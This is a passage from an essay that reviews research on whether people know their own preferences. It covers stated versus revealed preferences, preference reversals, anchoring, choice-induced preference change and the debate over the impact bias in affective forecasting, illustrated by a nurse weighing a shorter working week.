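The task favoured the participants in several ways. It listed nine attributes of each home in a table, whereas people choosing a real home may be influenced by an attribute that nobody has pointed out, without noticing. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the choices had no consequences. The models included only the nine listed attributes, and the researchers shuffled the order of the homes. If some people had tended to choose the home on the right, as people did with the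 stockings, the analysis would have treated this as noise. So the experiment shows that people can say how much they cared about the listed attributes, but not that they would have noticed other influences.

Individuals' accuracy also varied widely, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Their answers to questionnaires about how well they understood themselves didn't predict who was accurate. If Mara feels sure she knows why she refused the promotion, her confidence is only weak evidence that she does.

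### Emails, chatbot answers and news posts

Three studies from 2026 reach less encouraging conclusions. In the first, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), fifty people who often handled email at work read pairs of imaginary situations and chose the one in which they would rather have an AI program draft their reply. The situations varied in whether the email was urgent, whether the reply took much effort, whether the sender was important and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 choices, 750 in all, and then ranked these four factors by importance.

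On average, people ranked urgency first, but its correlation with their choices was about zero. The effort of writing had by far the highest correlation, at 0.597. Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from a simple score. Weighting the four factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Equal weights did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on people's behaviour reached 61.3%.

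This is weaker evidence of self-ignorance than it first appears. Effort ranked a close second, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. The correlations rest on only 16 situations. The best set of weights was only 3.6 percentage points ahead, even though it had the advantage of coming from the choices themselves. An average of zero can also hide real influences. If urgency makes one person want help and makes another prefer to write the reply herself, both can truthfully say that urgency matters to them, but their choices will cancel out in the average. People did want help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent unusual ones, which hints at this, although the difference was not statistically reliable.

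The second study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), examines the qualities people look for in a chatbot's answers. It uses data that another team collected in late 2023 from 1,396 people. The participants first said how important it was to them that an AI system's answers were factual, creative, safe and so on. They then put questions to several systems at once and scored the competing answers from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 scores in all.

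Length, which the survey had never mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to the scores. Answers that were longer by one standard deviation (a typical difference in length) scored 5.56 points higher on average. Chen and colleagues also measured signs of the qualities that the survey did mention, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words such as names to gauge factual content. On average, people who gave a quality high priority did not reliably give higher scores to answers that had more of it by these measures.

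The result changed when the researchers measured each system's qualities by how other people saw them. Participants who cared more about factual answers gave relatively higher scores to systems that other participants had found factual, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. The link disappeared when the researchers mismatched priorities and qualities, for example by pairing a concern for safety with a reputation for creativity. The link was modest, and the researchers added this comparison after writing their original plan, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it suggests that people's statements described something real that the word counts had missed.

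Longer answers also struck people as more factual. Someone who says she rewards factual answers may be right about the impression that moved her but unaware that length helped produce it. In the stockings study, people likewise talked about the fabric and not the position. Unlike position, length is a reasonable clue, because a longer answer may really contain more facts. People also showed some knowledge of how length affected them once they had thought about it. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

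In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they arranged a news feed for an imaginary person, it was of higher quality than one designed to maximize engagement.

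Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so their study can't show how common the gap is. It also doesn't show that anyone was wrong about their reasons. A young man may know that he opened a post because it was outrageous and also think that such posts are bad for him, like Ashwell with her extra drink. A company that looked only at his clicks would learn what catches his attention but not what he thinks of it.

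### Why the results differ

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other in a single experiment, but some of them have good support. The simplest is that the people choosing homes made 100 choices each, while the people choosing emails made 15 and the people scoring chatbot answers had a median of six conversations. Morris and colleagues found through simulations that they needed about 100 choices to recover one person's weights. With 15, researchers can hardly tell what one person cares about, so they have to pool data from people who may care about different things. Some of the apparent errors in people's reports in the 2026 studies may therefore be measurement errors.

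Accuracy also seems to depend on whether people recognise the influence as a reason. Size and traffic are familiar reasons for choosing a home, and the table listed them explicitly. Anyone who used them probably did so consciously, which is the kind of case Wilson later conceded. But the position of a pair of stockings or the length of an answer can affect a choice without anyone treating it as a reason. On this account, people can often say how much a reason counted but can't be relied on to list everything that influenced them.

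People's reports also differ from measurements in what they describe. "Factual" names a quality that a reader perceives, whereas a count of numbers and names measures the text. A person can accurately report the quality they like and still seem ignorant if their report is judged by such counts. Similarly, Mara says that she wants "freedom". She may be right that freedom attracted her to each of the jobs she has liked, without knowing that a short journey to work made her feel free. If so, a three-day week in a distant office might not feel free to her.

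Attention may help too, since the people choosing homes knew from the start that they should watch how they chose. The email study offers some indirect evidence. Lai and colleagues asked people to justify each choice as they made it, and 20.3% of the justifications mentioned urgency, while 27.5% mentioned effort (14.7% said that the reply would be complicated to write, and 12.8% that it was too simple to need help). When people looked back over the whole session, 66% mentioned urgency and only 32% mentioned effort. The reasons they gave while choosing were closer to their behaviour than the reasons they gave afterwards.

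Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails come to mind more easily because they are stressful, and that "I was short of time" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to make the effort". Either effect could influence Mara's account of the promotion, which she has probably told many times. "I wanted my freedom" makes a better story than "I didn't like him". If she had written down her reasons on the day, that record would be better evidence than her memory.

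### From past choices to untried outcomes

Suppose Mara can report what drives her choices as accurately as the best of the people choosing homes. She looks back at the jobs she has accepted and refused, and correctly says how much pay she was willing to give up for more free time. Knowing this can correct a wrong impression of herself, and it gives her and others some reason to trust what she says about the next job offer, if it is much like the earlier ones. Even trusting her about a similar offer goes a step beyond the evidence, because Morris and colleagues tested only what people said about choices they had already made.

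A weight also applies only to the range of options used to estimate it. In the model of the homes, a score of 0 stands for the smallest home on offer and 1 for the largest. If the homes run from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a weight of 0.75 on size measures how much a person cares about differences within that range. She might not want a home of 30,000 square feet, because she would have to heat and clean it.

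The same problem arises with days off. Suppose every job Mara has ever considered gave her two or three free days a week, and she always preferred three. Many rules fit her choices. Under one, every free day is worth one point. Under another, each of the first three is worth one point, and every further day takes away two because she starts to feel idle and cut off.

| Free days a week | Value under the first rule | Value under the second rule |
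| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (five-day week) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (four-day week) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (three-day week) | 4 | 1 |

Both rules fit every choice she has made, and under both she can truthfully report that a third free day was worth a point to her. But under the first rule she would prefer the three-day week to her current five days, while under the second she would prefer to stay as she is. She can't tell from her past choices which rule is hers. She might find out by imagining the fourth free day, but that means predicting how she would feel, and success at explaining past choices doesn't show that she is good at predicting her feelings.

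Mara's past choices also can't show how much she cares about things that have never varied. In every job she has taken or refused, the hospital had roughly the same number of nurses, and most of her friends were at work on weekdays. She has never had to give up anything to keep things that way. She may care a great deal about both, but even a perfectly accurate account of what drove her choices would include neither.

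## Whether there is always a settled preference to know

Mara's past choices fit two rules for how much she values free days. She may never have formed a preference about a fourth free day, in which case there is no fact yet about which rule is hers.

Suppose a friend asks whether she would rather work three days on 70% of her pay or four days on 90%. If she settled this years ago and has forgotten, thinking about it may bring the answer back, as the name Andy came back to Pam on the train. If she has never ranked the two, she can still think it over and give an answer, even a wise one, but she forms the preference as she thinks, and the wording of the question may affect it. More introspection can therefore help her discover a preference only if she already has one. It can also mislead her, because making up an answer may feel the same as finding one.

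One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the same question in different ways, since a settled preference should come out the same each time. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences between bets often depend on how the question is asked.

### Two bets

Take a safer bet with a 90% chance of winning £10 and a riskier bet with a 20% chance of winning £50. Offered one or the other, Mara picks the safer bet. Later, someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each of them, and she says £8 for the safer bet and £12 for the riskier one. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.)

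If her prices are right, the safer bet is worth £8 to her and the riskier one £12. She prefers £12 to £8, so she should prefer the riskier bet, but she chose the safer one. No utility function fits both answers. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. Far more people choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the riskier one than do the opposite, so simple carelessness doesn't seem to explain it.

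A common explanation is that a question about price makes people think of money, so they start from the £50 prize and don't adjust down enough. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Something similar could happen with working hours. Mara might choose a four-day week on 90% pay over a three-day week on 70%, yet demand more money to give up the three-day week than the four-day one. People choose in a referendum but name a price in a pay negotiation, so the two could lead to different working weeks for the same people.

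Lichtenstein, Slovic and many later psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through practice, with real consequences and feedback. On his view, Mara's first answers about bets are clumsy because she rarely bets, and they would settle if she played for money all afternoon.

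Both views allow that answers may settle with practice, but they differ over whether people who began with different questions would settle on the same answer. If they would, practice has revealed a preference they already had, whereas if each person settles near her first answer, practice has only made an accidental answer permanent. Even if Plott is right, Mara can't practise choosing a working week for the whole country the way she can practise choosing lunches or bets.

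### Steady preferences, unsteady answers

Another possible explanation is that people have steady preferences but express them imprecisely. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of the gap between choices and prices this could explain. In their model, each person has a fixed value for a bet. Whenever she chooses or names a price, she acts on that value plus a random error, which is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Errors in choosing and errors in pricing may differ in size.

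Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer the riskier bet. They make more mistakes when choosing than when pricing, so 40 choose the safer bet by mistake but only 20 price it higher. A researcher who compares 40% with 20% will see the usual pattern, though nobody's preference has changed. But errors of this kind can't put one figure above 50% and the other below it, provided that the errors don't depend on people's preferences and that preferences are spread evenly on both sides of the average. If 70% chose the safer bet and only 30% priced it higher, that would be evidence against steady preferences.

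O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this standard to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when valuing. In 45%, a majority favoured it in one task and a minority in the other, but the difference was large enough to rule out chance in only 20%. Most of the earlier evidence is therefore compatible with steady preferences, but this is a weak result because the standard accepts half of all possible pairs of percentages for the two tasks.

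They then used a stronger test on newer data, in which the same people had both chosen and priced bets. The data contained 84 sets of comparisons, with an average of about 815 people in each. In 77% of the sets by one method and 82% by another, they rejected the idea that average preferences were the same in choosing and pricing, assuming that preferences and errors both follow a bell curve. Surprisingly, people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when pricing in the rest, depending partly on the kind of bet.

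The failures might also come from the bell-curve assumption, since the prices people gave were not spread evenly around the average. But on the best data available, noise doesn't seem to explain everything. The answers weren't arbitrary either, since the estimated correlation between the preferences behind a person's choices and those behind her prices was typically at least 0.3 to 0.4. People's answers seem to depend partly on something fairly stable that they bring to the question and partly on how it is asked.

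### A number from nowhere

If people construct their answers, an irrelevant number might change those answers. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in 2003. They asked American students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and say whether they would pay it for goods such as a bottle of wine or a computer keyboard. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered more. The digits acted as what psychologists call an anchor, a starting number that pulls later answers towards it.

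The students' answers still made sense relative to one another, as they valued a fine wine above an ordinary one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness". It complicates Plott's view because someone could give consistent answers for years, and appear to anyone watching to have a settled preference, even though all her answers rest on an accidental first number.

Later attempts to repeat the finding produced smaller effects. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found that anchors only weakly affected the prices people gave for ordinary goods and for bets. Two years later, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original had. So a pollster who asks Mara whether she would give up half her pay, and then how much she would give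 up, may get a different answer from one who starts with a tenth, though it is uncertain how different.

### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing can also change a preference, or at least appear to. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several objects, choose between two of them and rate them all again. They tended to rate the chosen object higher the second time and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good and accepted something with faults. People reduce it by deciding that the thing they gave up wasn't so good.

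In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in studies that seemed to show that choosing something makes people like it more. Suppose Mara rates Lisbon and Vienna 6 out of 10 each as holiday destinations, though she likes Lisbon slightly more. Her ratings are imprecise, so the difference doesn't show at first. She then chooses Lisbon and later rates it 7. The choice seems to have raised her opinion of Lisbon, but it only revealed the preference she already had. After controlling for this, Chen and Risen found little or no remaining change in ratings.

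Researchers then redesigned the experiment to remove the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of the redesigned studies, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was modest but fairly secure, at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that it came from journals publishing only successful studies.

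Some psychologists go further and claim that choosing something makes people like it more, even when the choice was forced or random. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with small bets for real money. One bet paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some people first saw it next to a plainly worse bet, such as one with a 27% chance of £4.70, so they chose it. Others first saw it next to a plainly better bet, such as one with a 37% chance of £4.70, so they rejected it. Because the choice was obvious either way, people didn't give up anything worth having or learn anything about their tastes.

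Everyone then made eight choices, each between one of the first bets and a new one that was better in some ways and worse in others, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. People who had earlier chosen the first bets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had earlier rejected them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The analysis covered 586 people, after excluding anyone who had ever picked a plainly worse bet.

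These results don't conflict, because the people in Brehm's kind of experiment faced a real dilemma and the people choosing between these bets did not at first. The dilemma may be what changes preferences. But the studies also differed in what people chose between and in how the researchers measured preference, so the dilemma may not fully explain the different results.

Mara's choice was hard because refusing the promotion meant giving up money and status. Refusing it may have made her value her free time more than before. If so, she is right to say today that she values it highly, but her refusal is weaker evidence that she always did. The same may be true of the Swedes who kept the political opinions they had accepted by mistake.

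### The same patients, a few days later

The preferences discussed so far concern bets, wine and holidays, which people might not have thought about much. We might hope for more stable preferences on questions people see as moral. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list, how much they used to drink and how many years of life a transplant would give them.

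Each session had 60 such pairs, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they went against their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 34% for someone who tossed a coin for six answers. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and less consistent when each patient had several advantages.

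Keswani and colleagues also used each session's answers to model how the person was deciding. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time. If the inconsistency had been only noise, the time between sessions shouldn't have mattered, so the way people decided probably did change, though not much over two weeks.

The 147 people whose answers and models were both fairly stable came to rely more and more on the feature they cared about most, but the reason is harder to find. They may have worked out what they thought, which would be a reason to trust their last answers, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, which would be a reason to trust their first. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The experiment on rental homes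 gives some hope that people could report how much they had cared about each feature, but it didn't test whether they could say why this had changed.

Two weeks is also a short time for a moral view to change. The participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and a doctor who makes such decisions for a living might be more consistent.

### Options that resist ranking

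Sometimes a person thinks hard, knows all the facts and still can't rank two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options are good in such different ways that she may have no preference between them, even though she doesn't think they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "preferential gap".

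Philosophers often use a small improvement to tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. If Mara is indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a biscuit to the tea should be enough to make her choose it. But an extra £50 from the democracy would hardly settle the migrant's choice. Suppose she scores each option on freedom and security, and prefers one only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, while moving scores 3 and 8, so she ranks neither above the other. The £50 raises staying's security score to 3.1, which makes it better than staying without the money but still not better than moving.

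If a person's preferences are incomplete, no single utility function can represent them. Her values are incommensurable if there is no common scale on which to weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in economics as evidence that incomplete preferences occur.

The £50 test doesn't rule out that the migrant has a preference she can't find, since a person who was very unsure which option she preferred would also be unmoved by £50. But anyone who claims she has a hidden preference needs a reason to believe it exists, and her eventually boarding a plane or staying at home isn't one. She has to do one or the other, and if hard choices change preferences, she may come to prefer whichever she chose.

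Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people decide in stages. They judge the options by each of their values, then weigh those values against each other if they can, and then act. If so, Mara could have settled values but no settled preference. She may be sure that she cares about free time and well-staffed hospitals without ever having decided how much of one she would give up for the other. She would have to make that trade-off rather than find it by introspection, and she might reasonably make it differently if her mother depended on those hospitals.

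### What behaviour cannot settle alone

Anyone who interprets these experiments has to decide which answers are mistakes. When a student with high digits offers more for a keyboard, most people say the digits misled her. The online post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asks how anyone knows this. Nothing she does with the keyboards rules out the possibility that she simply likes paying more when her digits are high, absurd as that sounds.

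Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this thought into a formal argument. They were asking whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Suppose an observer already knows π, a complete list of what Mara would do in every situation. To explain it, the observer needs both R, a function that scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and p, the way she turns wants into actions, with all her biases and lapses. The explanation fits if p applied to R gives π:

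p(R) = π

Many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing can explain the same behaviour. Mara kept working five days a week when she could have worked three. Perhaps she wants free time but was afraid of losing her job. Perhaps she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Perhaps she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. Or perhaps she wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Observing her further can't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

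When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. If we take the sensible explanation of Mara and reverse both what she wants and how she acts on it, the two reversals cancel out. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The explanation on which she wants whatever she does is probably shorter than the sensible one, because it needs no account of her fears and biases. An observer who acted for Mara on the reversed explanation would work against everything she wants.

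People judge each other irrational all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what a person is likely to want and how she is likely to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone, but they don't conclude that people have no values.

Others reply that ordinary assumptions rule out most of the absurd explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Such people will forget things and take shortcuts, but they won't reliably pick the worst option. A reader who commented on the post proposed assuming only that people learn. Suppose a small child is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, she eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth, she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If she learns from experience, she prefers the cupcake,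 and an observer can then use her tears and smiles as evidence in other cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. But in the kidney study, people who took longer tended to give slightly less stable answers. A slow answer may reflect careful thought, or it may come from someone who has no preference yet and is trying to form one.

These replies still depend on assumptions, but they show that modest ones can rule out many interpretations of what a person wants, including the idea that Mara wants to be miserable. They help less with a more realistic disagreement about why she stayed on five days. Her brother thinks fear for her job kept her from what she wanted. Her mother thinks she values security and got what she wanted. Both treat her as a sensible person with limited time, and both can explain everything she did.

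Mara knows how the decision felt, and they don't. She remembers being frightened, but that doesn't tell her whether to count the fear as part of what she cares about or as something that got in its way. She may have decided this long ago, in which case she can try to remember. If she never has, she can't yet say whether she preferred five days or merely settled for them.

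## How well people predict their feelings about an outcome

Suppose Mara decides she prefers the three-day week, partly because she thinks it would make her happier. Psychologists call a prediction of how an event will make one feel an affective forecast. According to the Happier Lives Institute's research review *Affective forecasting* (2022), people usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but they are much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel. Mara is surely right that more free time would please her, but her vote also depends on how much it would please her, because she would be giving up pay and taking a risk with the hospitals.

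The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who did much of the early research, have argued that people predict their feelings about an outcome by imagining it and noticing how they feel. When Mara pictures a Wednesday in her garden, for example, she feels some pleasure and takes it as a sign of how she would feel then. If she is careful, she corrects for what she left out of the picture, such as the rain or the hundreds of free Wednesdays she would already have had.

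Each part of this can go wrong. She may picture only the best hour of an unusually good Wednesday. She may enjoy the picture because she is tired today. She may also correct the forecast too little or not at all.

### Sunshine in California

In 1998, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked nearly 2,000 students in the Midwest and southern California to rate either how satisfied they were with their own lives or how satisfied a student like themselves would be in one of the two regions. Students in both places expected Californians to be more satisfied, but Californians and Midwesterners rated their own lives about equally. The Californians liked their climate more, but climate had little to do with how satisfied people were overall. Quartz's *Why are we bad at predicting our happiness* explains that the students focused on the weather because the question drew their attention to it.

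This is only indirect evidence about affective forecasts, because the students were judging someone else's life, not their own future. It also doesn't show that a Midwesterner who moved to California would be no happier, since nobody in the study moved. But it shows how a comparison can distort people's judgments. If a pollster asks Mara to compare a three-day week with a five-day one, she will think about the two extra days off and is less likely to think about her marriage, health or noisy neighbours, which affect her happiness under either law.

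### Choosing while tired, hungry or cold

Even an accurate picture can mislead Mara if she considers it on a Friday evening after a hard week. She reacts to the thought of a free Wednesday as an exhausted person, but under the three-day week she would be rested. In 2003, the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this kind of error projection bias and expressed it in a formula:

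predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility here means how much a person gets out of something, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If α is 0, she predicts her future feelings correctly. If α is 1, she assumes she will feel exactly as she does now. If α is between 0 and 1, she knows her feelings will change but underestimates by how much.

Suppose an extra free day is worth 10 points to Mara when she is exhausted and 4 when she is rested. If α is 0.4, on Friday evening she predicts that a free day under the three-day week will be worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 points. If the lost pay is worth 5 points to her in either state, she expects to gain 1.4 points but will lose 1 once she is rested. Her prediction is 4 + 6α points, so any α above one-sixth would lead her to expect a gain. If she made the prediction at the end of a long holiday,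 when she was already rested, she would predict 4 points whatever her α.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let office workers in Amsterdam choose a snack that they would get a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. In this group, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Among workers who would get the snack straight after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger still influenced their choices.

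Economists have looked for the same mistake in what people buy. In 2007, Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. Someone who orders gloves on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want them later, and so be more likely to send them back. The economists estimated that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, a return was 3.95% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a return rate of 10% would rise to about 10.4%. The effect is small, but hard to explain if people only order what they expect to need, since a cold day gives them no reason to return more of what they buy.

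Meghan Busse and colleagues (2015) found larger effects in more than 40 million car sales. When the weather was 20°F warmer than normal for the place and season, convertibles' share of sales was about 8.5% higher than usual. After a snowstorm of about ten inches, the share of cars with four-wheel drive rose by about 6% over the next few weeks. People keep a car for years, so one warm week should hardly affect which one they buy. Busse and colleagues point out that projection bias is only one possible psychological explanation. A sunny day may simply make people think about driving with the roof down. In that case, the fault would lie in what they picture rather than in how they react to it.

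In the car market, a buyer in a snowstorm and a buyer in a heatwave make opposite mistakes. A referendum on the working week would be different, because most voters work five days a week. If they are all tired, they will all tend to overestimate how much they would value a free day, and their errors will not cancel out.

### Tenure, rejection and yoghurt

People can also fail to account for what happens after the event. In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post), and compared these forecasts with reports from people who had already been through the decision. The assistant professors expected the result to affect their happiness for several years. But among people who had learned their result within the past five years, those denied tenure were not reliably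 less happy than those who got it.

The tenure study was one of six in the same paper. Levine, Lench and colleagues later calculated how far people had overestimated their reactions in each (*Accuracy and Artifact*, 2012). The difference between predicted and actual feelings was 0.69 standard deviations for tenure, which is fairly large, and between 0.46 and 1.06 in four of the others. In the remaining study, on romantic relationships, it was −0.10, or practically nothing. The people who made the predictions in the tenure study were not the people who reported how they felt, which is an obvious weakness.

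Gilbert and his colleagues think part of the reason is that people are good at explaining away bad news but forget this when they predict how they will feel. In another of the six studies, students applied for an attractive job and were turned down, some by a single interviewer and others by a panel. Ten minutes later, those turned down by one interviewer felt better than those turned down by a panel, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. Students had predicted that who made the decision would make no difference to how they felt.

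People may also misjudge how their tastes will change with repetition. In 1992, Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people repeatedly eat yoghurt or ice cream while listening to a piece of music over eight days. The participants predicted how much their liking for the food and the music would change, but the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was close to zero. Someone who loved ice cream could still say that she would like it at the end of the week, but not whether she would like it more or less than at the start. Mara may likewise know that she would enjoy her first free Wednesday, but not whether she would enjoy her hundredth more or less.

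Later studies repeatedly found that people overestimated how strongly, or for how long, events would affect them. Gilbert and Wilson call this the impact bias. They attribute it partly to how quickly people get used to things, and partly to "focalism", the tendency to think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. In 2000, Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness more than it did, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game.

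### One question or two

In a typical study of this kind, researchers might ask people to imagine that their candidate has won an election and to predict how happy they will feel in general a few days later. After the election, they ask people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that many people, having just imagined a victory, misread the first question as asking how happy they would feel *about the victory*. If so, they predicted their feelings about the victory but later reported their general happiness.

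In one study, 394 students who had a clear preference in the 2008 American presidential election imagined, three weeks before the vote, that Barack Obama had won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's election. The wording made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted an average of 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result. John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

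The accuracy of the students' predictions depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question after the election. Judged by how happy students said they were in general, both groups had overestimated their reactions, Obama's supporters by 0.48 standard deviations and McCain's by 1.44. But when asked about Obama's election, his supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted, and McCain's were about as unhappy as they had predicted.

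The correlation between students' predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the election result and 0.30 for feelings in general. The higher figure probably overstates how well the students knew themselves, because it combines Obama's and McCain's supporters. Anyone could have predicted much of the difference in their feelings by knowing only that Obama's supporters would be pleased and McCain's would not.

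Another group of 200 students made similar forecasts about the 2012 election and then said what they thought the question meant. Of those who had predicted their feelings in general, 75% said they had taken the question to mean their feelings when the result came to mind. The figure was 81% when the two possible meanings were worded differently. Students who misread the question predicted stronger feelings than those who understood it.

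In a third study, Levine and colleagues tried to remove the misunderstanding. Psychology students predicted how happy they would be in general in the week after getting an exam grade. Half were first asked how happy they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that the general question was about something else. Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected.

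| Students who got a lower grade than expected | Predicted happiness (1–9) | Actual happiness (1–9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In general, usual question | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| In general, after the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| About the grade itself | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The extra questions reduced the average error by about two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. The students who understood the question still expected a bad grade to spoil their week more than it did. As a group, they predicted their feelings about the grade itself very well, but individual students' predictions had a correlation of only 0.31 with what they later felt. Levine and colleagues suggest the correlation was low because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a fail, and the students couldn't know which they were predicting for.

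### Wilson and Gilbert's objections

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. They sorted the results by whether researchers had asked participants how they felt about the event or how they felt in general, and by whether researchers had asked immediately or after a delay. The figures show how far participants overestimated their feelings, in standard deviations.

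| What researchers asked afterwards | Immediately | After a delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Only the figure of 0.80 was clearly different from zero. In 2013, Wilson and Gilbert replied that the impact bias was "alive and well". They argued that the analysis omitted studies that didn't fit, misclassified some questions as delayed, got the direction of some results wrong, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. After correcting for these problems, they found that people overestimated their feelings about an event by 0.53 when asked after a delay, and by 0.50 or 0.35 when asked immediately, depending on which studies were counted.

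Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of these changes, objecting that Wilson and Gilbert had reclassified selected studies without applying one rule to all of them. They also showed that even with the changes, people overestimated more when asked about their feelings in general after a delay. But the changes do matter to the other half of their claim, because if the true figure for feelings about an event is near 0.5, people overestimate those feelings too, only less. Only seven studies had asked people about the event itself immediately afterwards, and only seven after a delay, so classifying a few of them differently could change the answer.

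One disagreement was about how long a delay has to be to count. Gilbert and colleagues had asked some people to predict how bad they would feel after reading a newspaper story about a child's death. Others read the story, answered questions about how well written it was, and then said how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay, since the readers must still have been thinking about the story. Levine and colleagues tested this with a similar experiment. On a 9-point scale of how bad people felt, predictions averaged 4.92. Readers who reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.33. Those who first answered the questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

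So two minutes is enough for a strong feeling to fade considerably. This supports the way Levine and colleagues classify such studies, and they found no significant overestimate among readers who answered immediately. But those readers did feel 0.59 points less bad than predicted, and with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small bias.

Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might cause people to misread the question. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may focus on it, and therefore take the question to be about it. Levine and colleagues checked this in their election data and found that students who considered the election important were not significantly more likely to misread the question. In the exam study, the extra questions did not make students expect to think less about their grade. These results count against focalism as the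 whole explanation, although asking students whether a grade will affect their mood might itself suggest to them that the effect will be small.

Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect how they feel in general. They disagree about how much of this comes from the wording of the question, and about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself. The experiments on the election and the exam are better evidence on these points than either analysis of the earlier studies, because they changed only the question. They favour Levine's view, but they tested students on just two events, both of a familiar kind. Mara has probably seen her side lose several elections, but a nationwide change to the working week would be new to her.

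### Elections and birthdays since 2013

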